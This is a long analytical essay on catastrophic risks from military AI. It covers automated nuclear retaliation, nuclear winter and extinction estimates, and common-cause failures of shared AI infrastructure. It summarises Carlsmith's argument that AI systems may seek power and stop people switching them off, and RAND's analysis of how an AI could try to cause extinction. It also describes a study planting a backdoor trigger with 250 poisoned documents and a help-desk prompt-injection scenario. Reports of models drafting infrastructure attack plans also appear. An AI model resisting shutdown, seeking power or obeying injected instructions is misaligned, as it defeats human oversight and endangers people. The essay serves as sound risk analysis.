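A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want to be able to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once activated, Perimeter used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

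Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It also waited for an explosion, which made it less vulnerable to some false alarms than a policy of launching on warning. Leaders who trust such a system may feel less pressure to fire before they are sure of an attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version as a deterrent. But a fault in such a system could be catastrophic, and an AI version would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

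Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation for aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war to keep conquered territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. An automated system could make the threat more believable, because it would launch without regard for survival unless someone programmed it otherwise. A leader who hands over the decision resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other driver knows that only he can still swerve.

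They tested this idea with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should take part.

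The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for intervening | Expected chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 UK members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant change | 9 points lower | No significant change |

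In the 2023 experiment, strong opposition to intervening rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. Between 42% and 47% of participants still supported intervention in each version. For the 2024 experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike and the test harder.

The members of Parliament are the most relevant group. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. The sample was small, and each politician read both versions, in random order, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

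All three experiments also made the threat unusually believable, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In a real crisis, he would have to convince NATO that he had given up control, and he might prefer to bluff and keep it. The results show that automation could tempt an aggressor, but not that it would reliably work.

### AI in nuclear command today

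There is no public evidence that any state lets AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Paul Scharre, who developed the idea of a flash war, and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that AI in American nuclear operations is "taking a back seat". The Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They gave cybersecurity for command and communications as their example of continuing progress in the nuclear field.

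AI could still affect nuclear decisions through other systems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications, and that the network relies on AI to analyse incoming information. An AI-written assessment of a conventional battle might then reach people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, much as a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship reached officers planning a boarding.

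Some former officials want much more AI in nuclear command. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, calls a complete ban "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection but wants the president to keep the decision to launch. The improvement in early warning would depend on AI adding to the existing checks instead of replacing them.

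### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The table summarises their statements, which the Arms Control Association collected in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, reaffirmed in May 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
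| Britain | June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | August 2022, jointly with Britain and the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | November 2024, jointly with the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field |
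| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control |
| Pakistan | 2024 | Endorsed a summit document on human control, and has since urged all nuclear-armed states to support the principle |

The exceptions are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The word "automatic" may describe standing orders to officers, so the law doesn't prove that a machine would launch the weapons.

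The Chinese and American statements took years of diplomacy, but Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call them an agreement. The two governments published the same sentence after a meeting. Outsiders also cannot check what software a country uses in its command posts. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

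China's 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow AI to issue the warning that leads to that decision. The American promise also covers "informing" the president, which seems to include warning, but it does not specify whether a person must examine the original radar data or may just approve a machine's summary. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, notes that scholars still disagree about what meaningful human control requires. Russia has opposed putting that term into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

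Even Perimeter might satisfy most of these promises, since an officer in a bunker would still make the launch decision. A system that writes a president's list of options during an attack might satisfy them too, since the president would still make the choice. But if a language model drafted three military responses and left out waiting for confirmation, a president with ten minutes to decide might never consider it.

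## Would a nuclear war threaten humanity's survival?

Arguments about military AI often treat nuclear war and human extinction as the same event, as do people who campaign against nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a United Nations panel met for the first time to assess the effects of nuclear war. One of its members, the Nagasaki doctor and atomic bomb survivor Masao Tomonaga, told reporters he hoped to show that such a war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) covers a study for the medical journal The Lancet, in which 37 experts compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life people would lose to each. This measures harm but doesn't show whether anyone would survive.

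A nuclear war would kill people near the targets through blast, heat and radiation. Smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests around the world. The breakdown of trade and government could kill still more, including people in countries that nobody attacked. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat from a nuclear explosion can set fire to materials kilometres away, and the blast wave breaks buildings open and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose powerful column of hot air carries soot upward. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, can stay for years because there is no rain and little vertical mixing there. Sunlight heats the soot, which lifts it further, and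 winds spread it around the globe. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes this chain, which scientists in the 1980s named nuclear winter.

In 2022 Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting changes in light, temperature and rain to model crops and fisheries. They worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once its stores had run out. The table gives four of their scenarios, in which countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

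| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

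In the largest nuclear war modelled, farming regions cool by almost 15°C, and the four main crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. Famine kills about 15 times as many people as the bombs, and most of those who starve are in countries that weren't bombed. The food available in the United States, Russia and China falls by about 99%, so none of the three would be likely to survive as a functioning state.

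Humanity would survive in the estimate by Xia's team, which used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. Roughly a billion people would remain alive even if the deaths from the bombs and the famine didn't overlap. Australia and New Zealand fare best, although the team expects refugees to head there. The estimate omits some things that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and food that grows without sunlight. It also omits radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

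### The dispute over soot

Xia's team took the amounts of soot from earlier war scenarios and assumed the soot would reach high into the atmosphere. Their study therefore doesn't test whether burning cities would send that much soot so high, which is the question on which Robock's group and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories disagree.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and his colleagues, mostly at Los Alamos, where the first nuclear weapons were designed, simulated the fires that a war between India and Pakistan would start. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for the weather to remove it, and that cooling would be slight and brief, mainly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how much soot each group assumes and what kind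 of fire it expects.

Robock and his colleagues object that Reisner's group modelled a suburb, which contains less fuel than a city centre, used winds that were too strong, and simulated only 40 minutes of burning. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which drives smoke higher. Reisner's group replied that a firestorm is unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan because they are built mainly of concrete, and that its simulation had overestimated the soot by turning all the fuel into it.

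The objection about moisture is serious because later simulations of firestorms showed moist plumes rising much higher than dry ones. But it matters only if a firestorm forms. Hiroshima, a largely wooden city, had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 partly support Robock's side, since sunlight heated their smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, as his models predict. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war he models requires 250 times as much.

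Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have long tended to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in denying that smoke from a successful first strike could starve the attacker, because that would make the ability to strike first worth much less. He allows that neither side has been politically neutral. Their interests are a good reason to want independent research, but knowing them can't settle how high a smoke plume rises. The published studies do mostly agree that if a large amount of soot reached the stratosphere, the whole world would cool substantially.

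Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review, which came out in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout as instructed, and did not say which camp was right. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond afterwards. Uncertainty also grows at each step from the detonations to the effects on harvests. For future studies of a war between major powers, the committee proposed a baseline of 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest scenario, because it thought states were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Halving the number of warheads wouldn't necessarily halve the cooling, because the amount of soot depends on which places burn, and once smoke is thick enough, adding more makes less difference.

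Better data on the fuel in cities would help, since the committee found that scientists know much less about it than about the fuel in forests. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible mass of buildings across the contiguous United States. Settling the argument about India and Pakistan would require similar figures for their cities.

The UN panel has not yet published its assessment. Its report will go to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, still referred to the panel's work as continuing. Some of the panel's supporters have already drawn a conclusion. In an April speech, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, promised that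 the panel would not be alarmist, but also said everyone knows that a nuclear war would have "devastating, even existential consequences".

### Food that exists but does not arrive

The number of people who starve would depend on governments as well as on soot. For a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, Xia's team found that the remaining harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across the world. Without trade, about 2.5 billion would starve. Perfect sharing is wildly optimistic after a nuclear war, but a complete halt to the food trade is also an extreme assumption.

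The assumption that all food trade stops matters most in the smallest war. The team estimates that ending this trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, or some 350 million, without enough food even if harvests were normal. The estimate of 255 million deaths in the smallest war is lower only because it assumes people would eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. Much of this toll therefore comes from the halt in trade.

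Governments could close their borders. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from the explosions, when governments are least able to cope. The National Academies add that the global connections that spread this damage could carry help too. Neither organization can reliably estimate the size of these effects, because no economy like today's has been through anything comparable.

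Some harm would continue for generations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that damage to the ozone layer from a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over about a century. That toll would be far smaller than the famine's and would not threaten humanity's survival.

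### Estimates of extinction

Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, so the published figures are judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. This was his personal estimate after reviewing the science, and he thought it could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure was low partly because he thought New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape both the bombs and the worst of the cold, and he saw little reason why they should lose their technology and institutions.

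In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more people in a forecasting tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events in the near future, exchanged arguments for months and revised their answers. Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table shows the median answers for the period up to 2100. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

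| Outcome of nuclear war | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Dividing the lower row by the upper one gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought extinction would be if such a war happened: about 7% for the specialists and 2% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought humanity was far more likely to survive. But their extinction estimates in the lower row differ by a factor of seven, and success at forecasting events such as next year's elections is only weak evidence that someone can forecast human extinction.

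In 2025, a three-person RAND team led by Michael Vermeer asked whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could do it, rather than how probable extinction was. The team examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and changes to the climate, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an AI would most likely fail to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less smoke than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The report treats disease as more dangerous. A single germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000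 alive, but a combination of germs might come close to killing everyone, and the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide.

An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This weakens the argument that a false alarm or hasty launch could lead to extinction, because such a war would be an accident and nobody would be hunting down the survivors.

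Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry and could complete humanity's extinction by simple means over a very long time. This fairly answers the claim that extinction would be too difficult, but it makes the loss of control decisive and the nuclear war almost incidental.

### Collapse without recovery

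A better objection to RAND's test is that it counts only extinction, although a collapse from which the survivors never recover would also be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki define recovery as regaining enough capacity for a viable human future, even if today's institutions and technology are not restored.

Recovering from a nuclear war might be harder than recovery was for earlier societies, because people have already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore, and the survivors might fight again. But the survivors would inherit books, tools, domesticated crops and large amounts of refined metal, and in Xia's worst case there would be about a billion of them. A permanent collapse therefore seems much less likely than a terrible century or two, though perhaps more likely than extinction. No experiment or historical case can test this, because no society has ever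 lost industrial civilisation and had to rebuild it alone.

### One in 20,000

In the invented example of false reports between nuclear powers, AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war to 0.5%. If such a war had a 1% chance of ending humanity, the yearly chance of extinction from it would be 0.5% × 1% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The chance of the war itself is 1 in 200, so quoting that figure as the chance of extinction would exaggerate the risk a hundredfold.

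A 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction each year adds up to about 0.5% over a century, close to the specialists' estimate in the tournament and five times Ord's. If irreversible collapse is four times as likely as extinction, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe rises to 1 in 4,000. This fivefold increase depends entirely on the ratio of collapse to extinction, which nobody knows how to measure.

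The case for precautions doesn't depend on that number. If the war would kill a billion people, a 0.5% annual chance of it amounts to an average of five million deaths a year, and an extra check that halved the risk would prevent an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. Governments spend heavily to prevent far smaller losses. Counting only people alive today, a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of extinction amounts to an average of 400,000 deaths a year (8 billion ÷ 20,000), far fewer than the average from wars that humanity would survive.

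Extinction dominates the calculation only for those who count future generations. With Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction each year means an expected loss of 500 billion lives a year, 100,000 times the five million. Someone who accepts that reasoning may support much greater sacrifices, such as giving up a useful military technology. But checking the radar data again before launching a missile is worth the time on either view.

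## Could one AI failure disable many essential systems at once?

Armed forces depend on power companies, factories, ports and haulage firms, which increasingly buy AI models and computing from the same few suppliers. Some people fear that a single fault or attack could therefore stop many of them at once, perhaps during a war. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because something they share has broken.

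### The arithmetic of shared parts

Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>-20</sup>, which is practically never. If all ten need one component that has a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance that they all fail in the same month is about 1%, so this would happen roughly once every eight years.

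The average number of failures is the same in both cases, one system every ten months. Sharing a component makes the failures coincide, which matters because neighbours can help one town without power much more easily than ten. A large cloud company may be more reliable than the server rooms it replaces. If it fails in only 0.1% of months, each of its ten customers is a tenth as likely to fail as before, but losing all ten at once is still much more likely than when they had separate servers. Each company therefore has a good reason to switch, while the whole country bears the added risk.

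Most real systems lie between these extremes. If a shared cause accounts for 5% of each system's failures, the probability that all ten fail together in a given month is about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000.

Manual fallback weakens the comparison most. If each of the ten operators has an independent 80% chance of carrying on by hand, the chance that all ten stop falls from 1% to about one in a billion (0.01 × 0.2<sup>10</sup>). In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by closing switches by hand at substations. But The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisation could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Operators might also need the same diesel, spare parts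 and technicians, so their fallbacks could fail together.

Different versions of a program can still fail together, so using them helps less than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Language models from rival companies are trained on much the same text, so they may share weaknesses too.

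A failed model would also not stop every machine that people use it to manage. The controller on a waterworks pump usually runs a small fixed program that keeps working if a chatbot goes offline. But a failure in office systems can still lead to a physical shutdown. In 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut it down for days after criminals attacked its business computers. Losing a chip factory would have a slower effect, because it would stop the supply of replacements but leave installed chips working.

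### A faulty update

A well-documented failure of shared software happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crashes to a mismatch between the file, which required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, and the program, which supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read that piece of information.

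CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. Ten days later, the affected program had regained about 99% of its usual connections.

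CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. It now releases such files in stages, so a defect should crash a small group of machines before it reaches the rest. It also lets customers choose when to install them.

The defective file contained detection rules that were separate from Falcon's AI, so the outage is evidence about shared software in general. A bad update to an AI model might be harder to catch. A crash is obvious, but a model that began to overlook one type of fault in power transformers would keep producing confident reports. The update could pass every stage of a careful rollout if nobody checked those reports against the transformers.

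### Tampering with data and models

Saboteurs have long used hidden errors of this kind. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, malicious software with core components from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations without showing engineers any sign of a fault. One of its functions acted only when the simulated material was as dense as uranium or plutonium compressed for a nuclear explosion.

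An attacker could plant examples in a language model's training text that teach it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did this with 250 documents, in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their trigger phrase only made the models produce gibberish. Teaching a model subtle sabotage may take far more documents, but if an attacker succeeded, the sabotage would reach every company that built on that model.

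The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that routine military uses such as coding, data processing and handling IT requests can introduce risks into defence systems. For example, an AI assistant might read help-desk requests and be able to reset passwords. An attacker could send it a request containing hidden instructions to reset an administrator's password. The assistant might do so, because language models cannot reliably distinguish the text they are meant to process from the instructions they are meant to follow. The attacker would then have access to the network.

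Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that AI developers have skipped a step that nuclear engineers had to take, designing systems to meet a risk threshold. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, gave nuclear designers a threshold when he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies are in effect choosing one themselves.

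Without a standard, no one can test whether a system is "safe enough". But the lack of a standard doesn't show how much damage a routine tool could do, which depends mostly on what the tool has permission to change. An assistant that can only read requests might leak secrets, while one with administrator rights over thousands of computers could disable them all.

### Chinese models in American companies

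In November 2026, two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run because their developers publish the parameters. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August. Most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

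*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and inventory. Anysphere matters most for defence because other companies write software with its Cursor tool, and it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In an April letter to Anysphere, the committees warned that the defence industry could come to depend on such models (quoted in Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

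The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare the trend with the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees think models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

The comparison with network equipment is also weak because that equipment needs updates from its maker, whereas a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has a fixed copy that nobody in China can alter or switch off. In July the House Homeland Security Committee itself acknowledged that such models offer an alternative to relying on a few suppliers. Downloaded models can therefore make a simultaneous outage less likely.

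A flaw in the model from the start would remain. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted and checks model files cryptographically. That check proves that nobody has changed a file since publication, but it cannot reveal what the developer trained into the model. Uren finds the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect.

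Companies could also lose access to later versions of Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the parameters of its latest flagship model. Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, which is disruptive but faster than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment.

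### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks so that the region can survive the loss of one zone. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Accidents seldom hit two separate sites at once, but an enemy can choose its targets to defeat the backup.

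AWS first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In September it still could not restore the Bahrain facility or one zone in the Emirates (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026), and customers had to move their work to other regions. Some had permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Several banks had outages at the time of the strikes, but it is unclear whether the damage caused them.

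Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. An Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government data was in facilities in the United States, but that some contractors' data may have been affected. Heather Wokusch argues in The Diplomatic Insight's *AI Militarization, Data Centers, and the New Architecture of Risk* that military use turns data centres into targets and so endangers the hospitals, schools and banks that also use them. The strikes support her claim about targeting, whatever the Bahrain site held, because an attacker needs only to believe that the enemy's armed forces use a data centre.

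### One attacker, many networks

AI could also let one attacker cause simultaneous failures at organisations that share no supplier. In October 2026, suspected AI-driven attacks hit 16 South Korean financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a tool that can automate the search for weaknesses (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The intruders reached supporting networks but not the core banking systems. Even so, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3% in 11 days, so public alarm may spread the harm further than the attack itself does.

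Utilities face similar attempts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that US agencies have warned of attackers using AI-written programs against the Siemens controllers that run pumps and other machinery. But gaining access to a controller is much easier than wrecking a plant. An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed its refrigeration compressors by opening the right valves, which took knowledge of refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, lacked a working function to raise the chlorine level.

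AI may supply some of that missing knowledge. The security firm Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacks on water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models worked from information Frenos supplied, and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. In January, attackers who used Claude against a Mexican water utility found its monitoring screens but failed to reach the controls.

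The same skills help defenders. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that South Korean banks now use AI to test their own systems. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws first. But this head start may be short. According to the House committees, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build attacks at a comparable level about five months later.

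Finding a flaw also protects nobody until operators install the repair. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes that AI can discover and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. Installing repairs quickly, however, conflicts with releasing them in stages. A two-week staged release guards against another CrowdStrike outage, but leaves the last machines open to attack until it ends.

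### From an outage to a global catastrophe

| Event | Reach | Recovery | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million devices worldwide | About 99% within ten days | Mainly financial |
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Data centres in two countries | Some still offline after six months | Some data lost for good |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | 16 firms | Core banking systems not breached | About 100,000 records exposed |

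These failures were large and costly but mostly reversible, and none came near the million deaths that Maas and colleagues use as the threshold for a global catastrophe. An outage would probably have to last for months, affect many countries and coincide with a war to reach that threshold.

The evidence is weakest on how long the systems would stay down. Cities without electricity soon run short of clean water, food and medicine, so a blackout lasting months could kill a great many people. But technicians can usually restore crashed software in days. An outage of months would probably require broken equipment, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. No known cyberattack has done such damage across a national grid.

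There is better evidence that a failure can reach many countries. The CrowdStrike file reached many in little more than an hour, and hackers have used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. But these widespread incidents did little physical damage, and the incident at the food producer, which was physically destructive, was local. A catastrophe would need both wide reach and physical damage, because if some countries escaped, they could send food, engineers and spare transformers to the others.

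War is the most plausible addition, because it gives an enemy a reason to attack infrastructure and keeps repair crews away. Suppose a major war and a months-long blackout each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they were independent, the chance of both happening in the same year would be one in 10,000. If one in three such wars caused such a blackout, the chance would be one in 300.

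Even then, most of humanity would survive. An existential catastrophe would require something further, such as a nuclear-armed state mistaking the collapse of its networks for the start of an attack and launching its missiles. The danger is more immediate for a small country facing invasion, which might lose its independence because of a week without power, communications or payments, even if the rest of the world is unaffected. A week is more than three times the 48 hours in the survey on manual operations.

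## Could military AI lead to permanent rule by machines or by a few people?

Survivors of a long blackout or even a nuclear war would probably be free to rebuild. Military AI could also contribute to an outcome in which most people survive but never again have a say in humanity's future. Machines that stop obeying people could end up in charge, or a few people could use obedient machines to rule everyone else. Under the philosophers' definition, either would be an existential catastrophe if it were worldwide and permanent.

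### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about loss of control concerns AI in general, and military use strengthens some of its steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and can work out how power over people would affect those plans.

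Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. If training has given an AI system a slightly wrong goal, good planning may therefore lead it to acquire these things and to stop people from switching it off, even if it is not conscious or hostile.

The table shows how likely Carlsmith thought each premise was if all the earlier ones were true. The last column multiplies the figures.

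| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
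| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are rough personal judgements, and his low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to 40%. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so someone might treat the first two premises as certain. Multiplying his other four figures then gives about 10%.

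Military rivalry makes it harder to leave AI systems unused, even if they might seize power. Carlsmith imagines very intelligent chimpanzees that could design vaccines, win elections and devise military strategies, but might seize power if they got the chance. People who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. He also points out that an AI system could more easily take over automated weapons, factories and power grids than ones that need human workers.

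### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2023 there was little direct evidence of AI systems seeking power. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of a system doing so against its operators' wishes. She thought it hard to be very confident that the existential risk was either large or nonexistent.

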